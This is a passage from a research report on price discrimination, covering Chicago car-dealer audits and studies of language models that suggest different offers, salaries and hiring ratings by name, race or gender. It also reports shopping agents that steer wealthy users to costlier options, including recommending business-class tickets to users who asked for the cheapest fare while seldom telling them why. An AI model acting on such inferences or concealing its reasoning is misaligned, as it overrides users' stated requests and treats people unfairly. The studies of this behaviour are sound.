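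Other behaviour looks more like guessing what a customer would pay. Dealers opened at the full sticker price with 29% of the testers who were not white men, but with only 9% of the white men. That makes sense if dealers thought white men knew the price was negotiable. A Consumer Federation of America survey suggests this belief had some basis, since 61% of Black respondents thought sticker prices were not negotiable, compared with 31% of white respondents. Women were also more likely than men to think so, by a smaller margin. The survey included people who weren't buying a car, so it may overstate the difference among actual customers.

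Salespeople call this guesswork "qualifying the buyer". They look at customers' clothes and cars and ask questions such as whether they have been to other dealerships. Salespeople were more than two and a half times as likely to ask the other testers how they had got to the dealership as they were to ask white men. The answer shows how easily a customer could go elsewhere. Testers who revealed that they had no car got final offers about $127 higher, and those who mentioned visiting other dealers got offers about $122 lower, but chance could account for both differences. Dealers' profits were lower on Fridays, perhaps because a Friday customer has the whole weekend to visit competitors.

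Dealers also made buying harder for the testers who were not white men. They asked 38% of these testers for a deposit, compared with 26% of white men, and managers overruled the salesperson and raised the price in 7% of their visits, compared with 1.5% of white men's. Ayres and Siegelman suggest that dealers expected these customers to dislike haggling and tried to exploit that, but plain hostility could produce the same pattern.

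Fear of unpaid loans is a less likely explanation. All the testers said they had their own financing, although salespeople might not have believed them all equally. In the sales records that Scott Morton and colleagues studied, the extra amount that Black and Hispanic buyers paid was only slightly smaller among buyers who didn't borrow through the dealer. It was also nearly the same among buyers at the same dealership, so it did not arise mainly from minority buyers going to more expensive dealers.

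The suburban results fit the inference theory badly. Few Black people lived in the suburbs, so a Black customer had probably travelled some distance and was evidently willing to shop around. Dealers who noticed this should have offered a better price. Instead, Ayres and Siegelman estimate that dealers there asked Black testers to pay $64 to $264 on top of the usual gap, though none of the estimates is statistically significant. Dealers in all-white neighbourhoods also made Black testers final offers about $600 higher than dealers in all-Black neighbourhoods did. That difference could also be chance, but it is consistent with dealers worrying about prejudiced white customers. But dealers with that worry should have hurried Black testers out of the showroom, and they did the opposite.

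The survey doesn't explain why Black men got much worse quotes than Black women, since women were more likely to think that prices were fixed. Some dealers told a newspaper that middle-class Black men associated haggling with poverty and were reluctant to do it. But Ayres and Siegelman found no agreement among psychologists on whether Black and white people, or men and women, bargain differently. Darrell Parrish, a former car salesman, wrote in 1985 that salesmen sorted customers into types, with women at the top of the "typically uninformed" type. A salesman who believed this would quote women a high opening price whether or not it was true. The researchers could not separate correct inference from false stereotypes without knowing what dealers believed and how real customers behaved.

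Ayres and Siegelman suggest that dislike, rational guesses and irrational stereotypes may reinforce each other, and that it may never be possible to separate them.

### Why competition need not close the gap

Becker's theory implies that competition should gradually reduce discrimination. The employer who pays $2 an hour more than necessary has higher costs than an unprejudiced rival. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 1999) explains that such rivals can eventually drive discriminating employers out of business, unless the market has little competition. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare argue that less prejudiced firms can afford to buy out the others, so only the least prejudiced should survive. Prejudiced customers face no such pressure. The encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Taste For* notes that they can keep discriminating for as long as they are willing to pay for it.

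A dealer who quotes group B $2,000 because doing so is profitable has no such weakness. A rival could still offer $1,900, and another $1,800, until the extra markup was gone. But a lower offer only attracts customers who ask more than one dealer, and those who would pay $2,000 often ask only one. Scott Morton and colleagues counted the competing dealerships of the same brand within ten miles of each seller. If minority buyers paid more because they disliked haggling, nearby competitors should have reduced the difference in price. The difference was instead larger where there were more competitors, probably because Black and Hispanic buyers paid especially high prices in dense city neighbourhoods with many dealers.

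A dealer could compete by posting one low price for everyone, but may earn less that way. Ayres and Siegelman report that some dealerships earn up to half their profit from 10% of their sales. Suppose a dealership sells 100 cars a month and makes $60,000, half of it from ten customers who each pay $3,000 over cost. The other 90 each pay about $333 over cost. If the dealership posts that lower price for everyone, it has to sell 180 cars to make the same profit. Sales might rise that much. A newspaper headline from 1992 describes a Florida dealer who sold twice as many cars after dismissing his showroom staff. But a dealer who doubts that sales would rise by 80% will keep haggling.

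Car loans provide much better data on how concentrated these profits can be. Cohen (2006), in *Imperfect Competition in Auto Lending*, analysed lenders' records as an expert witness for borrowers suing them. When a customer borrows through a dealer, the lender tells the dealer what interest rate the customer's credit justifies. The dealer can then add to the rate and keep about three-quarters of the extra interest, usually without the customer knowing. At GMAC, General Motors' lending arm, 5% of borrowers accounted for 41.8% of all markup charges.

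Black borrowers made up 11.6% of Ford Credit's customers whose race was known, but they received 191 of its 500 largest markups, or 38.2%. One of these borrowers had a top credit rating and had borrowed $31,406. The interest based on the lender's risk was $7,391, and the dealer's markup added $15,390.

These figures, though not strictly price gaps, are hard to explain by the cost of arranging the loans. Even among GMAC loans approved instantly, the average markup was $393 for Black borrowers and $108 for white borrowers. The difference was smaller for borrowers with the best credit than for those with middling credit. Cohen's explanation is that people with excellent credit know it and can easily look for a better rate. For borrowers with the worst credit, legal limits on interest left dealers little room to add a markup.

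Nissan's lending arm banned dealer markups on its loans in November 1992, after finding that higher markups led to more defaults. It instead paid dealers according to the size, length and credit quality of each loan. Dealers rejected the plan, and the company immediately lost a significant amount of business. Lenders were competing for dealers, who preferred lenders that let them charge more, and customers didn't know about Nissan's lower interest rates. Cohen thinks a lender could have solved this problem by paying dealers a higher flat fee and advertising its lower rates.

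Competition can also push towards a single price. In 2005, General Motors was in financial trouble and offered all customers its employee discount to sell more cars. *How the Death of SUVs Reduced Race Discrimination at GM dealerships* (Ayres, 2005) suggests that the more uniform prices left dealers less room to discriminate. It quotes an advertising blog that saw this as part of the appeal, since only two of the seven employees in the commercial were white men. Customers could see from the advertisements what everyone else would pay, while the borrowers in Cohen's data had no such figure to compare with their own.

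### How an AI seller could reach the same pattern

A negotiation agent could pick up the pattern by copying people. Language models learn from human writing, which includes sales advice, stories about haggling and stereotypes like the one Parrish described. A model might quote women higher prices because it is imitating that writing, even if nobody had told it to seek profit. It could copy false beliefs as easily as true ones, and acting on the false ones would lose money for the seller it represents.

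An agent could also estimate on its own the most a customer would pay. Told to get the best price, it might treat a name, dialect or address as a clue to what the customer knows or would accept, much as a salesperson assesses a buyer. If this is why prices differ between groups, better information about the individual should shrink the gap. For example, if a customer mentioned a competing offer, the agent would have less need to guess from the name.

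Finally, training for profit could reward an agent for charging one group more. Suppose an agent starts with no stereotypes and quotes $500 or $2,000 at random to customers from groups A and B. For customers with names common in group B, the $2,000 quotes earn $560 per customer and the $500 quotes earn $140. For those with names common in group A, the $500 quotes earn more. Given enough sales, reinforcement learning would make the agent quote high prices to one set of names and low prices to the other, without being told what the names in each set had in common. The same process would tend to remove a false stereotype, because a needlessly high quote loses sales, but it would not tend to remove a stereotype that raises profit. In the example with 80% of customers in group A, a firm that made its agent ignore the names would give up $84 per customer.

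## Do language models suggest different prices for different people?

Language models often suggest different amounts of money for people who differ only in their name or stated identity. The most consistent gap is by gender. When asked what salary to offer or request, most models suggest a lower figure for a woman than for a man. Gaps by race are less consistent. When asked whether to hire someone, though, many models favour women and Black applicants.

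In all of these tests, the models only gave advice. They did not bargain, and nobody told them to make a profit. Any gap therefore comes from what a model already associates with a name or an identity, without any incentive to exploit that association.

### Offers for bicycles, cars and houses

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) ran a paired audit with prompts in place of human testers. In a typical prompt, the user wants to buy a car from a named person, such as Hunter Becker or Jamal Washington, and asks how many dollars to make the initial offer. They used 40 names, ten each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and chose first names that Americans in an earlier survey had consistently linked to one race.

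The prompts covered 14 situations, including purchases, salary offers, elections and sports rankings. Each was written at three levels of detail, making 42 templates. At the lowest level, the model got little more than the name and the kind of item. The middle level added a description, such as a car's make, model and year. The highest level also included a numeric reference, such as the car's $15,000 value in Kelley Blue Book, a widely used price guide. Salinas and colleagues sent every combination of name and template 100 times to a late-2023 version of GPT-4, which produced 168,000 answers. The table gives the average first offer GPT-4 suggested making to each group of sellers.

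| Item | Details in the prompt | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | None | $226 | $81 | $86 | $61 |
| | Description | $351 | $332 | $340 | $336 |
| | Description and $500 value | $396 | $394 | $394 | $393 |
| Car | None | $19,165 | $18,270 | $16,375 | $16,444 |
| | Description | $8,408 | $7,990 | $8,149 | $8,202 |
| | Description and $15,000 value | $12,475 | $12,447 | $12,258 | $12,372 |
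| House | None | $360,700 | $336,275 | $383,590 | $319,690 |
| | Description | $296,336 | $308,720 | $270,735 | $280,685 |
| | Description and $500,000 value | $449,750 | $449,600 | $449,375 | $449,450 |

When given no details, GPT-4 suggested offering a white man nearly four times as much for a bicycle as a Black woman. For a car, it suggested offering Black sellers $2,308 less on average than white sellers. For a house, the average difference by race was small enough to be due to chance, but GPT-4 suggested offering women $44,163 less than men.

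Describing the item narrowed the gap by race for a car but widened it for a house. Once the prompt said that the car was a 2015 Honda Accord, the gap shrank to $24, which could be chance. For a three-bedroom house in Austin, Texas, GPT-4 suggested $26,818 less if the seller had a Black name, and it now suggested more for women than for men. Some of its answers explained the difference by assuming that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. The prompt gave the city but not the neighbourhood, so the name could still influence that part of the estimate.

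Stating a value for the item in the prompt removed most of the gaps. GPT-4 then suggested about 79% of that value for the bicycle, 83% for the car and 90% for the house, almost regardless of the name. For the car, though, suggested offers to Black sellers were still $146 lower. That gap was small but too large to be chance, and it was larger than when the prompt only described the car.

The figure also has to be closely related to the answer. Asked about a Chicago city council election, GPT-4 gave Black and white candidates the same 43% chance of winning when the prompt described only their careers. When the prompt added that the candidate had raised $300,000, the estimates became 45% for Black candidates and 52% for white ones. A car's market value almost determines a sensible offer, but the amount a candidate has raised is a much weaker guide to their chance of winning.

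### A low offer to a seller is not a high quote to a buyer

The named person in these prompts is the seller, so a low suggested price hurts that person and helps the user who asked. In Chicago, the Black and female testers were buyers, and dealers quoted them high prices. Both outcomes hurt the Black or female party, but they may not have the same cause.

Salinas and colleagues did not ask what to charge a named buyer, so their test can't fully separate two explanations for low offers to Black sellers. A model may associate Black names with a willingness to accept bad terms, in which case it would also suggest high quotes to Black buyers, as the Chicago dealers gave. Or it may only associate Black names with cheaper belongings, in which case it would have no reason to charge Black buyers more and might even charge them less.

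The results fit the second explanation better. With no details, GPT-4 had to guess both what the car was worth and how far below that value to open. Most of the gap disappeared once the prompt identified the car, which suggests that most of it came from the guess about value. The $146 gap that remained when the prompt stated a value is better evidence of a difference in bargaining advice, since everything about the car was then the same. The closest parallel among the human studies is the iPod experiment, in which buyers made lower offers to Black sellers.

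The names are another limitation. Every Black name had the surname Washington and every white name had the surname Becker, so the surnames could account for some of the gap by race, but not the gap by gender. Names can also suggest a person's age or income.

Salinas and colleagues got broadly similar results from five other models, including Google's PaLM-2 and Meta's Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o, released in 2024, suggested $2,271 less for a Black seller's car when the prompt had no details. The difference fell to $63 when the prompt stated the car's value. For the house, GPT-4o still suggested $1,917 less for Black sellers when the prompt stated a value. That difference is only 0.4% of the price, but it is too consistent to be chance.

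### Salary offers and salary requests

Salinas and colleagues also asked GPT-4 what salary a firm should first offer a named candidate. The description gave the candidate's years of experience, and the numeric reference was the candidate's previous salary. A minus sign in the table means the Black candidates or the women got the higher offer.

| Job | Details in the prompt | White candidates' lead over Black | Men's lead over women |
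|---|---|---|---|
| Security guard | None | $315 | $256 |
| | Experience | −$424 | $251 |
| | Experience and previous salary | −$76 | −$198 |
| Software developer | None | −$1,340 | $1,035 |
| | Experience | −$30 | $895 |
| | Experience and previous salary | −$20 | −$76 |
| Lawyer | None | −$527 | $3,638 |
| | Experience | $2,110 | $5,235 |
| | Experience and previous salary | −$340 | −$605 |

Men got higher offers than women for every job unless the prompt included a previous salary. The largest gap, for lawyers, was about 7% of the men's offer. Offers showed no such pattern by race, and in most comparisons Black candidates got slightly more than white ones. Salinas and colleagues conclude from all their prompts together that names associated with Black women do worst, but the salary offers only partly support that.

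When the prompt gave a previous salary, GPT-4 suggested between 1% and 5% more than that amount, so candidates with the same previous salary got nearly the same offer. However, a woman whose last employer had underpaid her would get a lower offer than an equally qualified man whose employer had not.

A job candidate can also ask a model what salary to request. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues had four versions of ChatGPT suggest an opening salary figure for a recent graduate about to join Google. The graduate asked for advice in half of the prompts, and the hiring manager asked in the other half. They varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject, and sent 98,800 prompts to each version.

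When the graduate asked, all four versions suggested salaries about $1,000, or 1%, higher for "he" than for "she". When the hiring manager asked, the difference between "he" and "she" did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance in either GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

Other details had far larger effects. On average, GPT-4 suggested salaries $22,907 higher to graduates deciding what to request than to managers deciding what to offer. The newest version's suggestions to graduates were at least $20,000 higher than the oldest version's. ChatGPT gave people without an account an older version, which suggested lower salaries to graduates, so using it could reduce a graduate's suggested salary much more than being a woman would.

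Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, looked at race and migration as well as gender. Their prompts stated the user's identity outright, for example as female, Hispanic or a refugee, and asked what salary to request for jobs in five fields in Denver. They used five models but report salary results for four: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus. The models suggested substantially less for women than for men in various fields, and tended to suggest less for Black and Hispanic users and for refugees.

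Of 400 comparisons between two identities, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. Sorokovikova and colleagues plot the dollar amounts without listing them, so it is easier to tell how common the gaps are than how large. When they combined the identities that had received the highest suggestions into a "male Asian expatriate" and those that had received the lowest into a "female Hispanic refugee", the expatriate got significantly higher figures in 35 of 40 comparisons. Few people would mention all these details in one question, but an assistant that remembers earlier conversations might already have them.

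Like *What's in a Name?*, a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues compared the salaries that language models suggested for candidates with different names. The study found differences of up to 5% between groups of equally qualified candidates whose first names signalled different races and genders, according to *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Wording can carry part of the gap

A name is rarely the only cue to a person's race or gender in a real conversation or job application. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, then estimated a salary, acting once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert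 with fairness training.

In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the male and female versions also described the candidate differently. For example, a male version might use "decisive" where the female one used "empathetic". Differences by race were less consistent from model to model.

Keita and colleagues separated the two effects by swapping the descriptions on 300 résumés, so that some female names came with the male wording and some male names with the female wording. Male wording raised the estimate in every case they tested. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four of eight cases, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Removing names would therefore leave much of this gap in place. A negotiation agent that reads a counterpart's messages could respond to wording similarly,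 although these models read only résumés.

### Hiring decisions often favour women and minorities

The direction is often reversed when a model judges whether someone deserves a job. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and changed the names, pronouns and similar clues. This gave them eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight models then rated the candidates from 1 to 5.

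The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white candidates. To check whether the models were responding to the diversity of the Texas district, the researchers replaced it with a mostly white district in West Virginia and ran the test again on GPT-3.5. The results were similar. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, the differences in a version of the study with 11 models were often just a few percentage points.

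Other audits have found the same reversal, at least for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test by Rozado in which nearly all 22 models favored women across 70 professions. Race and gender can also interact. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit by An and colleagues, using more than 360,000 résumés, in which leading models gave Black men lower scores but Black women higher ones.

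Some tests find no reliable difference. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Vohra and Ravikiran varied only the names on applications in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking the model to rank applicants rather than rate them changed the results about as much as the names did.

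### What decides the direction?

The kind of question a model is asked seems to matter most. The clearest evidence comes from *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), which asked the same models three separate questions about the same 120 résumés. The models rated women as more qualified than men and were about 14% more likely to hire them. Yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini suggested lower pay for women on average. The overall pay gap was less than three cents per dollar. The paper is based on a 2024 thesis, and most of its models date from 2023.

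Newer models show a similar split between interview decisions and salary advice. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a telephone interview. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated men and women alike, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured women. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked the same three models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 what salary a candidate should aim for, and all four suggested higher salaries for men.

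The two studies used different candidates and prompts, so this comparison is less exact than the one by Gerszberg and colleagues. But Sorokovikova and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single study. When they asked models whether a user's answer to a test question was correct, every significant difference favoured women, even when the answer was wrong. Some of the same models then suggested lower salaries for women.

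One possible reason is that a yes-or-no answer is a coarse measure. A slight preference may not turn a "yes" into a "no", but it can easily change a salary by $1,000. Salinas and colleagues suggest that this is why an earlier résumé test found no bias by race or gender. However, the coarseness of the measure can't explain why the gap reverses.

Knowledge at Wharton suggests that developers may have overcorrected when they adjusted the models after training them on text. Developers may have worked harder to prevent discrimination in hiring decisions, which is a well-known problem, than to prevent gaps in suggested pay. The suggestions may also reflect real pay. Gerszberg and colleagues note that in March 2024 the average woman working full-time in the United States earned 84 cents for every dollar a man earned, so a model that repeats typical figures would suggest less for a woman. These explanations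 are plausible, but none of the studies tested them by changing how a model was trained.

Stereotypes about the topic also affect what a model suggests. When Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rank new professional basketball players, it placed players with Black names above identically described players with white names. The same model had suggested lower offers for Black sellers' cars. An overall preference for one race can't explain both results.

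Stating someone's race or gender openly has less predictable effects. Salinas and colleagues used names partly because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt gave a person's race. Similarly, according to *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 rejected the statement that women are bad managers but still preferred men's names when choosing someone to lead a management workshop. Yet the models that Sorokovikova and colleagues tested suggested lower salaries for women who stated their gender. In tests by Gerszberg and colleagues, two models had pay gaps about twice as large when pronouns signalled gender as when names did. Safeguards against openly biased statements evidently don't prevent pay gaps.

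### Have newer models closed the gap?

Most of the models in these studies are now old, and their successors may behave differently. Gao and colleagues found such a change in hiring decisions. GPT-3.5, the only 2023 model they tested, accepted white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants, and men 1.92 points more often than women. No later model significantly favoured white or male applicants. Some favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, or women, by up to 5.80 points.

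That trend depends heavily on one old model, GPT-3.5. Even within that generation of models, the direction of the gap changed with the task, since GPT-3.5 rated women and minority applicants higher in the teaching study by Gaebler and colleagues. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant difference by race or gender in Gao and colleagues' test.

Language models still suggest higher salaries for men than for equally qualified women. Born and colleagues asked the four models they tested 80,000 questions about candidates with the same qualifications, using first names and pronouns to signal gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, suggesting $15,915 more for men on average, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. In a separate set of 6,000 questions that stated the candidate's gender directly, the suggested salaries were $2,408 higher for men.

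When advising candidates on what to negotiate for, the four models also gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and company shares and relocation help higher priority for men. These differences closely matched how 500 American adults associated each benefit with caring for a family or earning money for one. A woman who followed the advice might ask for less money and put more of her bargaining effort into other things.

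Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average to someone who has said nothing about her own preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the models correctly predicted what women and men want on average. They did not test whether candidates follow the advice, so the effect on actual pay is unknown.

Their main test used only stereotypically white names, so it couldn't measure differences by race. Nobody appears to have repeated the bicycle, car and house prompts on models from 2026. The large differences by race in suggested purchase offers were therefore found in models released in 2024 or earlier, mostly in response to prompts that didn't say what the item was worth.

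## Do agents that bargain or buy get different results for different people?

Agents that bargain or buy get different results for different people, but very little of the evidence concerns race or gender. In the one experiment that told bargaining agents each other's race and gender, sellers apparently made slightly more from Latino buyers than from white buyers. Larger experiments found that shopping agents recommend more expensive options to users who seem wealthy, and that people's results depend on how they instruct their agents and which models the agents use.

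The models in the advice tests suggested a figure but did not negotiate. An agent that bargains has to respond to the other side's offers, so a bias in its first offer could shrink during the negotiation or grow, as the gap for Black women did in Chicago.

### When agents know each other's race and gender

Khaki and Choi (2026, *Mathematics*) had copies of GPT-4 Turbo bargain with each other as buyer and seller. The agents represented white, Black, Asian and Latino men and women. Buyers and sellers that knew the other side's race or gender made more profit than those in games where neither side knew.

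That result shows a price gap only if the seller gains more from some groups than from others. If it makes an extra $1 from every buyer, white men included, when it has information about who they are, its prices go up but are still the same for every group.

Some figures for that comparison come from a summary of the paper that OwnYourAI, a seller of AI services, published under the paper's own title, *Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games Using Multi-Agent Systems*. In the blind games, sellers opened at $48.50 and made a profit of $5.85. When sellers knew who the buyers were, they opened higher with women and Latino buyers. They made $1.03 more from Latino buyers than from white buyers, about 18% of the profit in a blind game. They also made more from women, but the summary doesn't give an amount. It has no figure for Black buyers, the group that fared worst in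 Chicago.

These numbers come from a marketing page and may not match the paper exactly. The page also leaves out how many games the agents played and how much the prices varied, so the $1.03 could be due to chance.

Khaki and Choi then tried to help the buyers who did badly by adding a persona to their instructions, and concluded that this can reduce the bias. According to OwnYourAI, one persona told the buyer to pretend to be desperate and to beg. Buyers with this persona made counteroffers that were 13% lower, and their negotiations lasted 23% longer.

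OwnYourAI reports that buyers gained $6.13 to $6.65, which is hard to believe. Sellers made only $5.85 in the blind games, so a gain that large would have wiped out most or all of their profit. The figures may mean that buyers' profit rose from $6.13 to $6.65, a gain of 52 cents.

Whatever its size, the gain doesn't show that the seller became less biased, because begging may work for any buyer. If white buyers' agents begged too, they might get the same discount, and the gap would return. A proper test would give the persona to buyers from every group and check whether the gap between them shrank. OwnYourAI also points out that the persona leaves the disadvantaged buyer to solve the problem.

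One experiment on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, can't show much about current agents. The explicit labels are another weakness, because customers seldom tell a seller their race. A model may respond differently to a label than to a name, and in the advice tests, openly stating someone's identity had unpredictable effects.

It is also unclear whether the buyer or the seller caused the difference. In Chicago, the buyers all followed the same script, so the dealers must have caused most of the gap. Here, a language model also played the buyer. If that model knew it was playing a Latino woman, the role may have made it bargain less firmly, and the seller would have made more without treating anyone differently.

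Other experiments of this kind are hard to find. Researchers who study bargaining agents usually vary something other than race or gender. For example, *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?* (2024) describes simulated buyers and sellers with personalities based on the five broad traits that psychologists use most often. Vaccaro and colleagues compared warm agents with dominant ones. Salinas and colleagues used names that signal race and gender, but only in requests for advice. So nobody seems to know whether a current model would charge a Black buyer more than a white one after a full negotiation.

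### When a buyer's own agent guesses what the buyer can afford

A buyer's own agent can also treat people differently. Many people let an agent read their email, calendar or purchase history so it can choose things that suit them, and those records reveal a lot about their income.

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested whether agents use such information to choose more expensive things for richer people. They ran 325,000 trials on 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. In each trial, an agent searched a fixed catalogue of 200 options and recommended five. The options were flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), health insurance plans in Colorado ($85 to $1,350 a month) or PhD programmes in computer science. Prices were the same for every user, so the agent could change what someone would pay only by recommending different options.

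The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, one for each combination of five traits with two levels each: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood income. For instance, a wealthy Alex's inbox had an email about a tax return with $847,000 in capital gains, while a poorer Alex's had one with the same subject line about a wage of $31,400.

Every user made the same requests, such as "Find me a flight". Priyanshu and colleagues then calculated:

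gap = average price recommended to the 16 wealthy users − average price recommended to the 16 poorer users

Each wealthy user was matched with a poorer user who had the same job, health, life events and neighbourhood, so the comparison was in effect a paired audit by wealth. The table shows the gaps for five of the models when the agent could look up the user's whole profile.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | PhD programmes, per year |
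|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | unreliable |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category with reliable data, although nobody had told the agents to consider what users could afford. The data on Gemini 2.5 Flash's PhD recommendations were unreliable because it too often recommended programmes that weren't in the catalogue.

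More capable models were no better. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall, and within the GPT-5 family the gap in recommended flight prices rose from $13 for the smallest model to $107 for the largest. Switching providers might not help much either, because models from different companies tended to recommend expensive options to the same users. But the behaviour isn't inevitable, since GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials and still recommended similar flights to everyone.

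Prices mostly rose when the agents knew about the user. Compared with trials in which the agent knew nothing about the user, flights cost an average of $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poorer users. Insurance plans cost $172 more a month for wealthy users and $14 less for poorer users, though the $14 difference could be due to chance.

A more expensive recommendation isn't necessarily worse. Wealthy users tended to get direct flights, better cabins and insurance with lower deductibles, which many of them might want. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether users would have been happier with something cheaper.

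### When the user asks for the cheapest flight

The harm is easier to see when users ask for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

These prices are averages over the five recommended flights, so even an agent that recommended the five cheapest would have averaged more than $91, the price of the cheapest ticket. The $208 is the difference between the average prices for wealthy and poorer users, although Priyanshu and colleagues describe it in one passage as the excess over the cheapest option.

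In one trial, a user asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago. An agent that knew nothing about the user recommended a $91 economy ticket. An agent with access to the user's data read three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket. Agents seldom told users that they had considered anything besides the price, so a user would have had to search for flights on their own to find the cheaper ticket.

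Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the agents interpreted "cheapest" as the cheapest option that user would be comfortable with. An explicit price limit leaves less room for that interpretation. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap was close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Part of that improvement is arithmetic. The cheapest ticket cost $91, so an agent that obeyed the $200 limit could not recommend two users flights that differed in price by more than $109. But the gaps fell far below $109, which suggests that the limit also made the agents less likely to guess what the user wanted. Stating a market value had a similar effect on GPT-4's suggested offers for cars and houses.

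### What happens when the user hides something

A user might try to solve the problem by hiding sensitive information from the agent. The next table shows how the flight gap changed when Priyanshu and colleagues restricted what the agent could see.

| What the agent could see | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole profile | $198 | $92 | $177 |
| Profile without finances | $4 | −$1 | $17 |
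| Profile without job | $224 | $123 | $197 |
| Profile without neighbourhood | $214 | $99 | $178 |
| All ten emails | $59 | $41 | $91 |
| Any two of the emails | $248 | $149 | $175 |
| Subject lines only | −$2 | $0 | −$1 |

Hiding the user's finances removed nearly all of the gap, but hiding their job widened it, probably because the agents then relied more on the financial details. For insurance, hiding the job raised GPT-5.5's gap by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month.

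Agents could also infer wealth from emails when no profile stated it. The gap was larger when they could open only two emails than when they could open all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the two emails about finances first in 97% of the two-email trials, so it had little other information to use in its decisions. When agents could open the whole inbox, they also saw other details, and the financial information had less influence.

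Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that hiding individual traits isn't enough, because an agent can infer wealth from whatever remains. That is plausible, but their experiment can't fully test it, because every combination of traits appeared equally often. Half of the wealthy users had hourly or entry-level jobs, and half of the poorer users were executives or senior professionals. Once the finances were hidden, a job or neighbourhood gave no information about them, so the gap between wealthy and poorer users had to be close to zero. Among real people, executives usually have more money, so an executive who hides a bank balance but not a job title would probably still get more expensive recommendations.

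The experiment has other limits. The users and catalogues were artificial, each user made only one request, and the contrast between rich and poor was extreme. The agents also did not negotiate. An agent that did could act on the same guess by conceding sooner for a client who can afford it. Something like that may already happen, since buyer agents with larger budgets won smaller discounts in the simulated car and electronics sales described at the start.

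### Does this apply to race?

Priyanshu and colleagues did not measure the effect of race. They gave every user the same name, and the trait they call "demographics" was only neighbourhood income. Wealth is not a protected trait in US law.

If anything, steering by wealth would often have the opposite effect to the Chicago dealers' quotes. White Americans are wealthier than Black Americans on average, so a larger share of them would get expensive recommendations. If Claude Opus 4.8 classed 40% of white users and 20% of Black users as wealthy, the flights it recommended to white users would cost about $40 more on average with a flight gap of $198 (0.2 × $198). That would not be a price gap as defined earlier, because Black and white users with the same finances would get the same recommendations.

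The more worrying possibility is that an agent that can't see a user's finances could guess them from the user's name. These agents looked for clues to what a user could afford and acted on them without being told to. An agent that associated a Black name with a low income might recommend cheaper flights, which could save the user money, but it might also recommend insurance with a higher deductible. In the PhD trials, agents tended to recommend higher-ranked programmes to wealthier users and fully funded ones to poorer users. An agent that wrongly took a Black student to be poor might never show that student the higher-ranked programmes.

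A seller's agent might instead use a customer's name to guess whether they would shop around, as the Chicago dealers apparently used race. Priyanshu and colleagues tested only buyers' agents, so their results can't show whether a seller's agent would do this. Repeating the trials with different names and the finances hidden would show whether a buyer's agent treats race as a sign of wealth.

### When people instruct their agents differently

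Two people who use the same model for the same purpose can get different prices because they write different instructions. Even small differences in wording can matter when an agent shops. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop. The agents were less likely to choose the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and viewing a product's details carried an artificial cost.

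Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), measured how much instructions matter in a negotiation over a used car, a 2020 Toyota Camry in the Chicago area with 45,000 miles. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the two agents had $4,000 to divide.

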